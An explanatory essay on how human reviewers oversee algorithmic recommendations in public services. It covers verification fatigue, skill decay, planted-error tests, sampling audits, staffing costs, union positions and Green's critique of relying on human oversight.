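If a system is wrong in two cases out of a hundred and an official checks ten cases a day, she meets an average of one wrong recommendation a week, and in more than a third of weeks she meets none. She has to read every file as if it might be the wrong one, although 49 times out of 50 her attention changes nothing. Her name is on every decision, and if she misses an error, she may not hear about it for months.

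Checking an algorithm's recommendations and writing decisions by hand are both tiring. An official has to think about the case to write the letter, but she can confirm a recommended category without doing so, which means she has to rely on effort alone to keep concentrating.

Constant monitoring and checking can overwhelm people's attention and make their decisions worse. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a survey of research on what goes wrong when people work with AI, calls this *verification fatigue*. It also reports that too many warnings lead users to ignore the important ones. An office that responds to missed errors by adding more alerts could therefore make the problem worse.

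The volume of material to review is a separate cause of strain. *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* describes an industry panel that Tate and Yang held for business students in New Zealand. Employees who know little about a subject can now generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting. Tate and Yang estimate that a report's writer used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that the reviewer now does more than 80%.

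The reversal alone doesn't necessarily give the reviewer more work. If a report used to take 32 hours to write and 8 to review, and writing now takes 2, review rises from 20% to 80% of the total time, but the reviewer still spends 8 hours on each report. Her workload grows when the author uses the 30 hours saved to write 15 more reports, which take another 120 hours to review.

Panellists said that reviewers sometimes have to "let it go". Tate and Yang also report burnout and high turnover in the organisations they spoke with, but they give no figures and do not say how many organisations they consulted. They describe how the overload arises but do not establish how common it is.

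### Surveys of workers who supervise AI

The most widely reported figures come from *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had at some point experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity, according to *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (Axios, 2026).

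That question asks people to identify AI as the cause of their tiredness, which they may not be able to do, and it doesn't separate using a tool from checking its output. Another comparison from the survey is closer to a reviewer's job. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that workers whose AI tasks needed a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting generated text, put in 14% more mental effort and reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload.

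These findings are self-reported, and the workers were not randomly assigned to their tasks. People with demanding jobs may have both more to check and other reasons to be tired. The Decoder reports that rates ranged from 26% in marketing to 6% in legal departments. Lawyers check text as part of their job, so their low rate suggests that checking does not exhaust everyone, though they may also have used AI less.

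Fatigue may make the checks worse. Affected workers reported 39% more major errors than other AI users, and 34% of them intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others. An office that loses experienced reviewers must rely on newer ones, who know less about where the system fails.

In a second survey, Glean, a company that sells AI software to employers, worked with university researchers to question 6,000 full-time employees in the United States, Britain and Australia around the turn of 2026. According to InternetUA's *Замість полегшення — вигорання* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the employees spent an average of 6.4 hours a week checking, correcting and otherwise supporting AI tools. Those who spent a disproportionate amount of time on this work were 73% more likely to be looking for another job. Yet 75% of all respondents thought AI made them more productive.

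BCG and Glean both sell help with introducing AI, so they have an interest in presenting fatigue as a problem that better implementation can solve, though they may be right. Neither survey followed people over time, but researchers led by the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying a technology firm with 200 employees. Rogelberg reports that they found AI increased workloads, which led to more burnout, and that employees had less of a boundary between work and the rest of their lives. The firm's staff did not have caseworkers' statutory duties or members of the public waiting to see them, but the study is better evidence than a single questionnaire of what happens once the initial enthusiasm fades.

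Satisfaction and strain can rise together. Another BCG survey covered 11,749 white-collar employees in 14 countries. *AI reshapes jobs while increasing mental demands* (Malinga, 2026), which concentrates on the South African results, reports that 67% of regular AI users had higher job satisfaction, but that the work had also become more mentally demanding. A manager who asks reviewers only whether they like the new system could miss the added mental demands.

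### The warning about Australian public servants

On 30 October 2026, Ikini Frape, a delegate of Australia's Community and Public Sector Union (CPSU), told a federal inquiry that administrative tasks can be "essential for giving the brain a break" during complex work. If AI takes over these tasks, public servants may be left with only the stressful ones. AAP reported the evidence in The Queenslander's *Burnout warning as AI rolled out for public servants* (2026).

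The warning is a union representative's prediction. Frape cited an American study on critical thinking, but the news report mentions no measurement of burnout among Australian officials. *AI promises to free workers from grunt work* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that psychologists have made the same argument about routine tasks. A third of Dutch workers think AI will make their jobs mentally harder, according to a study by the research organisation TNO reported in *One-third of workers expect AI to make their jobs mentally harder* (NL Times, 2026), but this too is an expectation.

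In the BCG survey of American workers, however, people who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower, The Decoder reports. Burnout here means emotional exhaustion, which the researchers distinguish from the mental fatigue of supervising AI. A caseworker might be glad to be spared two hours of typing after a difficult interview, but still end the day more tired if her manager fills the time with another one.

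The union's own earlier survey was also fairly favourable. In 2024, 68% of the public servants who answered said AI saved them time and 72% said it helped them do their job more effectively, according to CPSU's *Artificial intelligence*. But only 12% of respondents used it in their daily work, so these answers are weak evidence about people who check its output all day.

### How checking can weaken the skill it needs

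Before the employment office had its software, counsellors read each jobseeker's history and made their own estimate of the person's chances of finding work. Now they start from the category the software assigns. They get plenty of practice at comparing that category with the jobseeker's file, but less at making their own estimate, which they need to do to notice when "low chance of work" is wrong.

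In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes away the ordinary work that keeps people able to deal with abnormal situations. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model this problem in an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. Staff lose part of their skill in each period, and practice and training replace it only after a delay. The organisation decides how much practice to pay for.

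In the model, a better checker can leave people less able to work without it. The table compares the least and most informative checkers in the numerical example.

| Share of errors found | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| While the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| When it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The organisation with the best checker keeps up no routine practice, because extra human skill adds so little while the checker works. The model assumes that managers foresee the loss and accept it, so this can happen without carelessness. Staff rebuild their skill after the failure, and the gap shrinks to six points within ten periods. The percentages depend on costs and rates of forgetting that Gan and Gan chose for the example, so they are not forecasts for any office.

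The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed. Decision support usually fails on one case at a time and without any signal, as when it leaves out a forklift licence. A reviewer who has lost the habit of forming an independent view is therefore at a disadvantage whenever a recommendation is wrong, even when the system is running normally.

Delays in training matter as well. Suppose an office always needs ten officials who can judge a case unaided, loses a tenth of them each quarter because they leave or get out of practice, and takes four quarters to train new ones. Training that starts today cannot help for the first three quarters, so the office must begin with

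10 / 0.9³ ≈ 13.7

or 14 officials. If it waits until only ten are left, it will fall short for most of a year.

Gan and Gan cite research that found unused cognitive skills decay faster than physical ones. Airline pilots who rely on automation, for example, keep their manual control better than the thinking that manual flight requires. In a study of 126 pilots, recent practice predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did. Judging a case is almost entirely cognitive, so 20 years' experience may protect an official's judgement less than she expects.

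### Measurements from colonoscopy

Medicine has the best direct measurements of how people work without AI after a period of using it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and detection software can mark possible growths on the live image. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced this software but still did some examinations without it. They compared these unassisted examinations with those from the three months before the centres introduced the software.

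Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors as they worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The Polish figures are the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The Norwegian figures are the share in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

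| | Poland, experienced doctors | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Before the software | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Using the software | Not compared | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Later, without the software | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The fall of six percentage points in Poland is statistically significant, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several reasons critics have given for doubting that the fall reflects lost skill: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly.

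Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last periods. This is reassuring, but with only six experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows for a fall in their rate from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study by the last period. They would normally have improved in that time, which could hide a loss caused by the software.

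Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors worked without the software on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. A doctor who is used to seeing a box around each growth may search less actively when the box is missing, then recover the habit of searching after a few weeks without the software. A reviewer who uses decision support every day is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

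To separate skill loss from other changes over time, researchers need a group that never had the tool. Wang and Baiocchi define the *skilling effect* as the results of people who have just lost a tool after using it, minus the results of comparable people who never had it. A negative value means that using the tool has made people worse at working without it. Neither colonoscopy study included a group that had never had the tool.

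The medical findings apply only partly to casework. A doctor using detection software still carries out the whole examination and keeps practising. An asylum caseworker who receives a finished summary can skip finding the important passages herself, so she might lose more skill. An employment counsellor, however, still talks to jobseekers, and software does little to reduce his practice at that. Laboratories can also confirm what doctors find, while an employment office rarely learns what a counsellor overlooked. The medical evidence is a good reason to test reviewers' unaided judgement, but an office can't use it to predict how much skill they will lose.

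### When assistance helps people learn

New staff may gain from the same tools. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while using the software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with such software scored better on quality measures once they worked independently. However, the study covered only six doctors and used existing records.

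How people use assistance seems to matter more than whether they have it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises an experiment in high-school mathematics in which students with unrestricted AI did better than students without it during practice, but worse when they later worked on their own. A tutor that guided students through the steps largely prevented the harm. The paper also cites an experiment that found immediate benefits and no detectable change in skill afterwards, so a loss of skill is not inevitable.

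In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. The more useful finding for supervisors is that AI users did better with help than without it. A supervisor who sees a new caseworker handle cases quickly with recommendations may therefore overestimate how much she is learning.

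Asking staff whether their skills have faded is a poor substitute for a test. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) points out that professionals may not notice a decline, or may play it down because admitting it would make them look bad.

### Assessment work that nobody records

Part of an official's professional standing comes from being the person who works out what a case needs, but much of that work goes unrecorded. *Detective Work and Invisible Assessments* (Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen, 2025) is based on extensive fieldwork in front-line offices of Nav, Norway's largest welfare institution. Caseworkers there searched several sources for clues and made many small judgements about what they found, but often did not write down the reasoning that guided the search.

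Suppose a counsellor notices that a woman's payslips stop two months before the date she gave for losing her job. He asks why and learns that she had been caring for her mother, which affects the help she needs. The file may show only a corrected date. A manager who relies on such files to decide what to automate will underestimate the counsellor's contribution, and a model trained on them cannot learn what prompted his question. The research does not measure how often systems miss things for this reason, but it explains why caseworkers may feel that a score replaces only the part of their work that gets recorded.

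Case managers value some tasks more than others, so they may be happy to hand some over. *Are case managers willing to entrust counseling tasks to artificial intelligence?* (2025) examines three things that might influence their willingness: how much discretion a task involves, how important contact with the client is, and the case manager's attitude to technology. An office that asks staff only whether they are "for or against AI" measures just the third. A case manager might want software to prepare appointment letters but object to it advising someone who has just lost her job.

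*Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021), an earlier Danish study, found that caseworkers valued AI when it strengthened their case to management. A score can therefore support an official's standing if she can use it to argue for a course of action her manager would otherwise refuse to fund.

*Algorithmic Decision-Making in Public Services* (2026), a conference paper listed by Finland's Hanken School of Economics, describes two public services where employers introduced algorithmic decision-making to make the services easier to provide. The change instead eroded staff's critical competence, and many citizens had bad experiences as a result. The paper urges employers to preserve that competence when they design such systems. The two cases show that this can happen, but not how often it does.

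### Less paperwork and more time for clients

Many social workers in the United States already use AI to speed up documentation and reduce administrative work, according to the *AI SW Survey Report* (2026), a national survey by the University of Texas's Moritz Center. The report describes their attitude as cautious optimism. They expect greater efficiency and capacity, but also want strong ethical safeguards and continued human oversight. *Clinical social workers' perceptions of large language models* (2026), based on interviews with 21 clinical social workers, also lists help with administrative tasks as a benefit. The interviews followed an exercise with ChatGPT and a video demonstration, so the responses are partly first impressions.

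These sources offer stronger evidence that AI can reduce routine writing than that officials then spend more time with clients. Whether they do depends on how managers use the saved hours. Rebecca Hinds, who leads the institute behind the Glean survey, gives a contrary example from customer service, where employees who enjoy talking to people increasingly have to supervise AI agents instead.

### Conditions that seem to make a difference

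One of the clearest differences in the surveys is between kinds of task. A caseworker is likely to find it a relief when software fills in an address, but perhaps not when it drafts a four-page decision that she has to verify.

The number of tools may matter too. In the BCG survey of American workers, people using up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, but those using four or more reported much lower productivity. Fatigue was less common where managers provided training and support. Neither result proves a cause, since well-run offices may both support their staff and avoid buying too many tools. The Berkeley researchers suggest confining AI work to set blocks of the day and taking breaks before difficult decisions. This is sensible advice, but they based it on their observations and did not test it in a trial.

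The evidence on skill favours keeping some unaided work. The mathematics experiment suggests that learners benefit when a tool makes them do the steps themselves, and the pilot studies suggest that practice has to be recent. Broader claims have less support. LSE's *Banking AI Gains Without Hollowing Workforce Capabilities*, a reflection by public policy students, argues that AI most easily automates the tasks through which professionals develop judgement. Social Europe's *AI's real danger is what it does well* warns that institutions could lose decades of accumulated knowledge. Tate and Yang fear that employers who stop hiring juniors will have no expert reviewers later. All three are plausible and consistent with Gan and Gan's model, but they are opinions about the future.

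Some industries require workers to practise regularly, even without evidence that their skills have faded. An American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming the job. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. The EU's AI Act requires reviewers to be competent, but Gan and Gan point out that it does not specify how they should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

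## How employers can test the checking and improve its conditions

Practice keeps reviewers able to find errors, but their employer also needs to know whether reviewers find them in ordinary cases. The acceptance rate is the easiest figure to obtain. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reports this figure in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and says it raises questions about whether officers judged for themselves.

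Once an office knows how many recommendations are wrong, it can use the acceptance rate to work out the most errors reviewers could have caught, as the Polish profiles showed. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 2% of all recommendations, they caught at most a fifth of the errors. They may have caught none, because every override could have been of a correct recommendation.

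A high override rate also limits the share of overrides that can have corrected an error. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 20%, at least three-quarters of the overrides rejected a recommendation that was right.

Both calculations need the true share of errors, which the acceptance rate does not show. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, therefore treats the number of rejections only as a starting point for further investigation. The authority had published its guidelines by the end of July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

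### Planted errors

The Dutch authority suggests "mystery shopping", in which an office deliberately gives reviewers misleading data or wrong recommendations and records whether they notice. Security screening already works this way. The EDPS reports that Threat Image Projection software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether he found them.

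Suppose the employment office takes 30 closed cases, changes one important fact in each, and mixes them into the counsellors' normal work. The counsellors find 12 of the 30 errors, or 40%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 58%, so the office can't tell whether its staff usually find a quarter of such errors or more than half. If it planted 120 errors and they found 48, the interval would narrow to between 32% and 49%. If the office gave its staff more time and they then found 18 of 30, the improvement would be encouraging but could still be due to chance.

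Results for individuals are much less reliable. If ten counsellors receive three planted errors each, and every counsellor has a 40% chance of finding each error, about two of them will find none (0.6³ is 22%), and a manager who disciplined those two would be punishing them for bad luck.

The test can also mislead in other ways:

- The planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, or staff may recognise a case they have seen before.
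- Frequent planting makes staff more alert than usual. If two recommendations in a hundred are wrong and the office plants another five, staff meet errors more than three times as often as they normally would.
- A high score may come from rejecting too much, so the office must also count wrongly rejected recommendations, as it should when it tests a training course.

An error planted to test reviewers must never affect a real claimant. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends planting errors regularly only where this harms neither individuals nor the reviewers' performance. Closed cases with invented names are the safest to use, but the office still has to stop any letters and payments they trigger.

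The employer should also repeat the test after staff have used the system for some months. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), an opinion article by a social psychologist, describes research in which systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people were less able to detect even obvious errors. A good early result may therefore be a poor guide to how well staff will detect errors later.

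### Second decisions on a sample

Planted errors cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of. To study real mistakes, an office can ask a second official to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation or the first decision.

Suppose a second official decides 200 cases without seeing the software's recommendation and disagrees with it in 40. The original reviewers, who saw the recommendation, followed it in 38 of those 40. These 38 may not all be errors, because officials also disagree with each other. A third official therefore decides the same 40 cases unaided and agrees with the software in 22. Competent people evidently differ on many of these cases. The recommendation still seems to have strongly influenced the original reviewers, since they followed it in 38 cases and the third official, who had not seen it, agreed with it in only 22. To find out whether it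 led them to the right answer, the office needs a panel with more time and, if possible, information about what happened later.

The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example sampling rate. If an office makes 1,000 decisions a month and 2% are still wrong after review, it would find an average of two wrong decisions in a monthly sample of 100. In about one month in eight it would find none, so it should combine several months before drawing conclusions.

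The EDPS report recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The office must then weight the results. Suppose it examines 50 of its 100 high-risk cases and finds five errors, and examines 45 of its 900 other cases and finds one. Without weighting, the error rate is six in 95, or about 6%. But the five errors represent ten among all the high-risk cases, and the single error represents 20 among all the others, so the best estimate is 30 in 1,000, or 3%.

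In an audit toolkit, the ICO expects an organisation to document its sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance in its test plan, and to report the results to senior management. If managers set the target after seeing the results, it is of little use because they can choose one the office has already met.

At an hour each, 200 second decisions take 25 working days. They usually come too late to help the people concerned, and nobody corrects errors in cases outside the sample. The main danger for staff is that a supervisor uses "sampling" as a pretext to go through the files of someone she already distrusts. This is much harder if software picks the cases at random and the second official doesn't know who handled them.

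### Logs of time per case

Software can record when a reviewer opens a file and when she signs the decision. If she signs three minutes after opening a 50-page transcript, the log can show that she didn't check it properly. A longer interval doesn't prove a proper check, because the file may have stayed open while she was away from her desk. The log also misses conversations with colleagues and documents read on paper.

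Logs of how long checks take are more useful if employers also plant errors for staff to find. If the typical check falls from 18 minutes to six over a year and staff still find 60% of planted errors, they have probably learned to work faster, but if they now find only 40%, they have probably become less careful.

A time log can easily become surveillance, because it gives the manager a daily figure for each person with no extra work. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to question an algorithm openly. An office can reduce this risk by explaining the tests beforehand, reporting results by team, and using individual results for feedback instead of appraisal. If an official signs 40 decisions in ten minutes, a manager has to ask why, starting with how many cases the official had that day.

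The EDPS checklist recommends performance indicators for oversight, such as error detection and override frequency. Override frequency is useful to watch but would make a bad target, because a reviewer who has to override 5% of recommendations could do so by rejecting correct ones.

### The cost of better conditions

Suppose an office handles 100 cases a day. Each would take an hour by hand, but staff instead spend 20 minutes checking the software's recommendation, or 2,000 minutes a day for all cases. The table gives rough costs for six improvements. The figures are invented, so an office should replace them with its own.

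| Change | Assumption | Extra staff minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Protected checking time | Ten more minutes for every case | 1,000 |
| Own judgement before the recommendation appears | One case in five, at 40 extra minutes | 800 |
| Equal effort to accept and reject | A one-minute reason for each of 98 acceptances | 98 |
| Closer checks on risky cases | A second 20-minute check for ten cases | 200 |
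| Shared responsibility for errors | A two-hour analysis of one error a week | 24 |
| A route for reporting faults | An hour to read and answer reports | 60 |

All six would more than double checking time, to 4,182 minutes. This is still 30% less than the 6,000 minutes needed to decide every case by hand.

### Protected time and a first judgement

Most of the evidence for protecting review time comes from cases where managers did not protect it. Robodebt was an Australian scheme that automatically calculated welfare debts between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices. According to the EDPS, investigations found that many processed the notices without a proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The case shows that targets can prevent proper review, but it does not establish how much time a review needs.

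The Dutch authority says the ideal length of a review depends on the context. It advises organisations to test a system with reviewers before introducing it and to measure how much time they need. If careful checks take 25 minutes on average in the test and each reviewer has 400 minutes a day for casework, each can handle at most 16 cases a day. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. A maximum protects staff only if managers don't turn it into a daily target and count a five-hour hearing as more work than a one-page form.

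Radiology provides some support for asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the recommendation. Some radiology departments encourage doctors to do this, and the EDPS says the delay can help reduce automation bias. It is not a complete remedy, since the Douglas County caseworkers discussed each report before opening the score and then mostly defended the view they had already formed.

Judging a case before seeing the software's recommendation takes almost as long as deciding without the software, so an office that requires it in every case gives up nearly all the time saved. Requiring it in a random fifth of cases gives staff regular practice at judging unaided. It also gives the office a record of how often they change their minds after seeing the recommendation, and in which direction.

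### Equal buttons and second reviewers

When officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, as with the Home Office's immigration tool, an employer can ask for a short reason in both cases. Staff may soon paste the same sentence into every acceptance. To save time, the employer can instead ask for a reason in a random fifth of cases, whether the official accepted or rejected the recommendation. In the example, this takes about 20 minutes a day instead of 98, but the office loses most of its written reasons for overrides, which are often the most useful.

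Equal buttons for accepting and overriding a recommendation would probably have changed little in Poland, where the software recorded every override. One adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it", according to a study cited by the Dutch Data Protection Authority. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An employer that redesigns the screen therefore also has to look at what trainers and managers tell staff about overrides.

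The EDPS checklist recommends that more than one person independently review each decision that has legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. This covers nearly everything a benefits office decides, so most offices will have to choose a smaller group of cases to review this way.

Two reviewers can work one after the other or separately at the same time. If each finds 40% of errors and they work independently, at least one of them will find

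1 − 0.6² = 64%

of the errors. The gain disappears if both miss the same ones, for example because the file lacks the document that would reveal them. It may also shrink if the second reviewer sees a respected colleague's signature and reads less carefully. Separate reviews avoid this problem, but the office then needs a procedure for settling disagreements.

An office should choose risky cases for extra checks by how much a mistake would hurt the person, as well as by the system's own score. Software may give a result a high confidence score even when it has missed an important fact. In the UK, extra checks on some cases cannot replace the ordinary check on the rest, because the ICO's draft guidance does not accept spot checks.

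### Shared responsibility and fault reports

After an error, the EDPS checklist recommends a root-cause analysis to find out what went wrong and why. If the counsellor misses a forklift licence, he may have been careless, but the licence may also have been on a second screen that nobody had time to open, or the supplier may have changed the form the week before without telling anyone. In the last two cases, disciplining the counsellor would not prevent the next error.

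The EDPS takes this approach from industries such as aviation, where problems labelled "pilot error" often result from poor training, procedures or design. Experience in those industries makes the approach sensible to copy, but does not show how it affects caseworkers. The Dutch authority says that reviewers should not be punished for a mistake but may still face consequences for incorrect decisions. Employers therefore have to tell staff what can lead to consequences. They could reasonably excuse an honest error made during a real check, but not a decision signed unread by someone who had time to read it.

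Fault reports matter because a single reviewer rarely sees a pattern. If 20 counsellors each see one file a month in which the software has ignored a licence, each may take it for an isolated slip. Someone who receives all 20 reports can see that the software isn't reading that field. In an example from the Dutch authority, a manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but has never been told how to correct the system.

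The EDPS checklist goes further and gives reviewers "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system if they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. In the example office, a halt would triple the staff time needed for each day's cases, and claimants would wait longer. An employer could limit the extra work and delay by letting any reviewer pause one type of case and requiring a manager to decide within a day whether to pause the rest.

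### Bargaining over the time saved

The software in the example nominally saves 4,000 minutes a day, or about eight full-time posts, but the six changes need 2,182 of those minutes. The employer can therefore cut fewer than four posts if it makes all six changes first. Cutting eight would leave nobody with time to make them.

At the inquiry where Australia's CPSU warned of burnout, its leader, Rebecca Fawcett, said governments could mistake the extra capacity from AI for budget savings, The Queenslander reports. She wanted public servants to have a genuine role in designing and introducing AI. At a union meeting of 400 people, 98% voted to pause automated decision-making in complex cases until the government adopts a "clear and mandatory" framework, though people who attend such a meeting are unlikely to be typical of all staff. The delegate Ikini Frape asked who is responsible for a mistake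 and how staff can speak up when the system is wrong, "as they tried to do during robodebt".

In a June 2026 statement, New Zealand's largest trade union, the PSA, welcomed AI that makes public servants more productive but objected to the government's plan to cut 8,700 jobs. It argued that no country has evidence that AI can replace public sector workers on that scale. It also backed a think tank's recommendation that AI should augment rather than replace human judgement in decisions affecting people's rights, and called workforce training essential.

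In the UK, the FDA, a union for senior civil servants, has published an employer's view. *Agility of deployment* (Donaghy, 2026) presents an interview with Joe Griffin, the Scottish Government's most senior official, about leading an organisation as it shrinks, working with unions to shape change, and using AI to make public services more human. *Technology cannot replace trust* (Civil Service World, 2026) is more critical. It discusses an "AI-enabled" restructure at the Department for Business and Trade and argues that reform "must be done with staff, not to them".

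In 2020 the main European federations of unions and employers, including public service employers, signed a framework agreement on digitalisation. It sets out the general principle that humans should remain in control of AI at work and leaves national unions and employers to put it into practice. The EDPS wants workers' representatives to have "a seat at the table" when organisations design systems for hiring or managing work.

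At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because, after cutbacks, "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans involved. A State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saves staff about two hours of a 40-hour week.

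Employers have good reasons to want speed, because claimants waiting for money benefit from faster decisions and a thorough check of a trivial case takes time that a harder one needs. Rojas was also speaking about AI tasks in general, not about refusing someone a benefit. But an agency with no staff to check its decisions doesn't solve that problem by adding an official's signature. It has to either automate openly, with the safeguards the law requires, or use the software for fewer cases.

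The Australian and New Zealand unions' public demands concern consultation, training, jobs and responsibility. They do not set a minimum time for a check or a maximum caseload, and neither does the European agreement. The EDPS checklist, a voluntary self-assessment that the regulator wrote for EU institutions, is more specific. A union could use it to ask the employer to measure checking times in a trial, set the maximum caseload from the results, and cut no posts until staff have shown that they still find planted errors.

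### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Better working conditions could also make a bad system easier to defend. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents and argued that they rely on a kind of supervision that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide. By assuming that people can, Green argued, the policies legitimise systems that agencies should not be using.

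Policymakers usually want officials to override an algorithm because they don't trust its accuracy or because it leaves out something important. Green argues that an agency should improve an inaccurate algorithm or stop using it, since people tend to override algorithms in harmful ways. If the algorithm leaves out something important, Green says the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm, because people give too much weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises.

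In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court relied on human oversight in a contradictory way. It allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so a score that may never change a decision has no purpose.

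Human oversight can also shield the people who chose a system from blame. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the technology blamed its users. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not chosen to buy the system, which the chief himself said was wrong 96% of the time.

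Later evidence on whether people can supervise algorithms is mixed. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending, giving some of them recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias and others recommendations from a system that was not. The EDPS reports that they were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that they tended to put their company's interests first. But in the Colorado child protection trial, social workers seem to have decided better with a risk score. Green's first flaw therefore looks too general to apply to all systems, but it is a sound reason not to assume that any particular review works.

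Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, for instance by asking people to decide provisionally before they see the algorithm's suggestion. But even perfect review would not resolve the objection that some systems, such as police facial recognition, are unjust however accurate they are. More effective review might make such systems harder to oppose.

He proposes *institutional oversight* in two stages. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must first explain in writing why the algorithm is appropriate and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. It must then publish this report, and may use the algorithm only after public review and approval. This would move the burden of proof from the caseworker, who now has to show that a recommendation is wrong, to the agency, which would have to show that the system and its checks are good enough.

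Regulators and campaigners have since adopted parts of this position. Under the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not go into use until its risks have been dealt with. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the Open Rights Group, proposes that the UK adopt assessments before deployment, authorisation limited to specified uses, regular audits and compulsory incident reports. It also proposes sunset clauses, under which permission for a high-risk system expires. These would address the risk that a single approval becomes outdated when the supplier changes the model or the office uses it for something else. In its comments on the ICO's draft guidance, the American campaign group EPIC raises an objection similar to Green's. It fears a loophole in which a person presses a button while the system makes "all the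 meaningful decisions".

Institutional oversight has problems too. An agency that wants a system has a reason to produce favourable evidence, and a public report can become as much of a formality as a caseworker's signature. Approval also takes time, and in the meantime officials continue to make any mistakes the system might have prevented.

### The cases nobody planned for

The best reply to Green is that no review before launch can anticipate every case. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives examples of problems a person would spot quickly. An algorithm may treat a very large amount as a sign of fraud when someone has misplaced a comma. It may draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person's address is protected. A monitoring system may flag a warehouse employee for starting late when he was at the dentist.

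Once the agency knows about the problem, it should change the system to account for protected addresses, as Green could argue. But somebody has to notice the first such case, and the person affected needs a correct decision before the supplier delivers an update. Some facts will never be in the data, such as the contract that a jobseeker signed yesterday and has brought to the meeting.

Suppose an office makes 20,000 decisions a year and one in 200 involves an exception of this kind, affecting 100 people. If reviewers find 40% of these exceptions, as they did with the planted errors, they help 40 people whom no advance approval would have helped, and miss 60. Helping those 40 people is a good reason to keep individual review. Since it would still miss the other 60, there is also good reason to make the agency publish its detection rate before it uses the system, and to give everyone who receives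 a decision an easy way to contest it.
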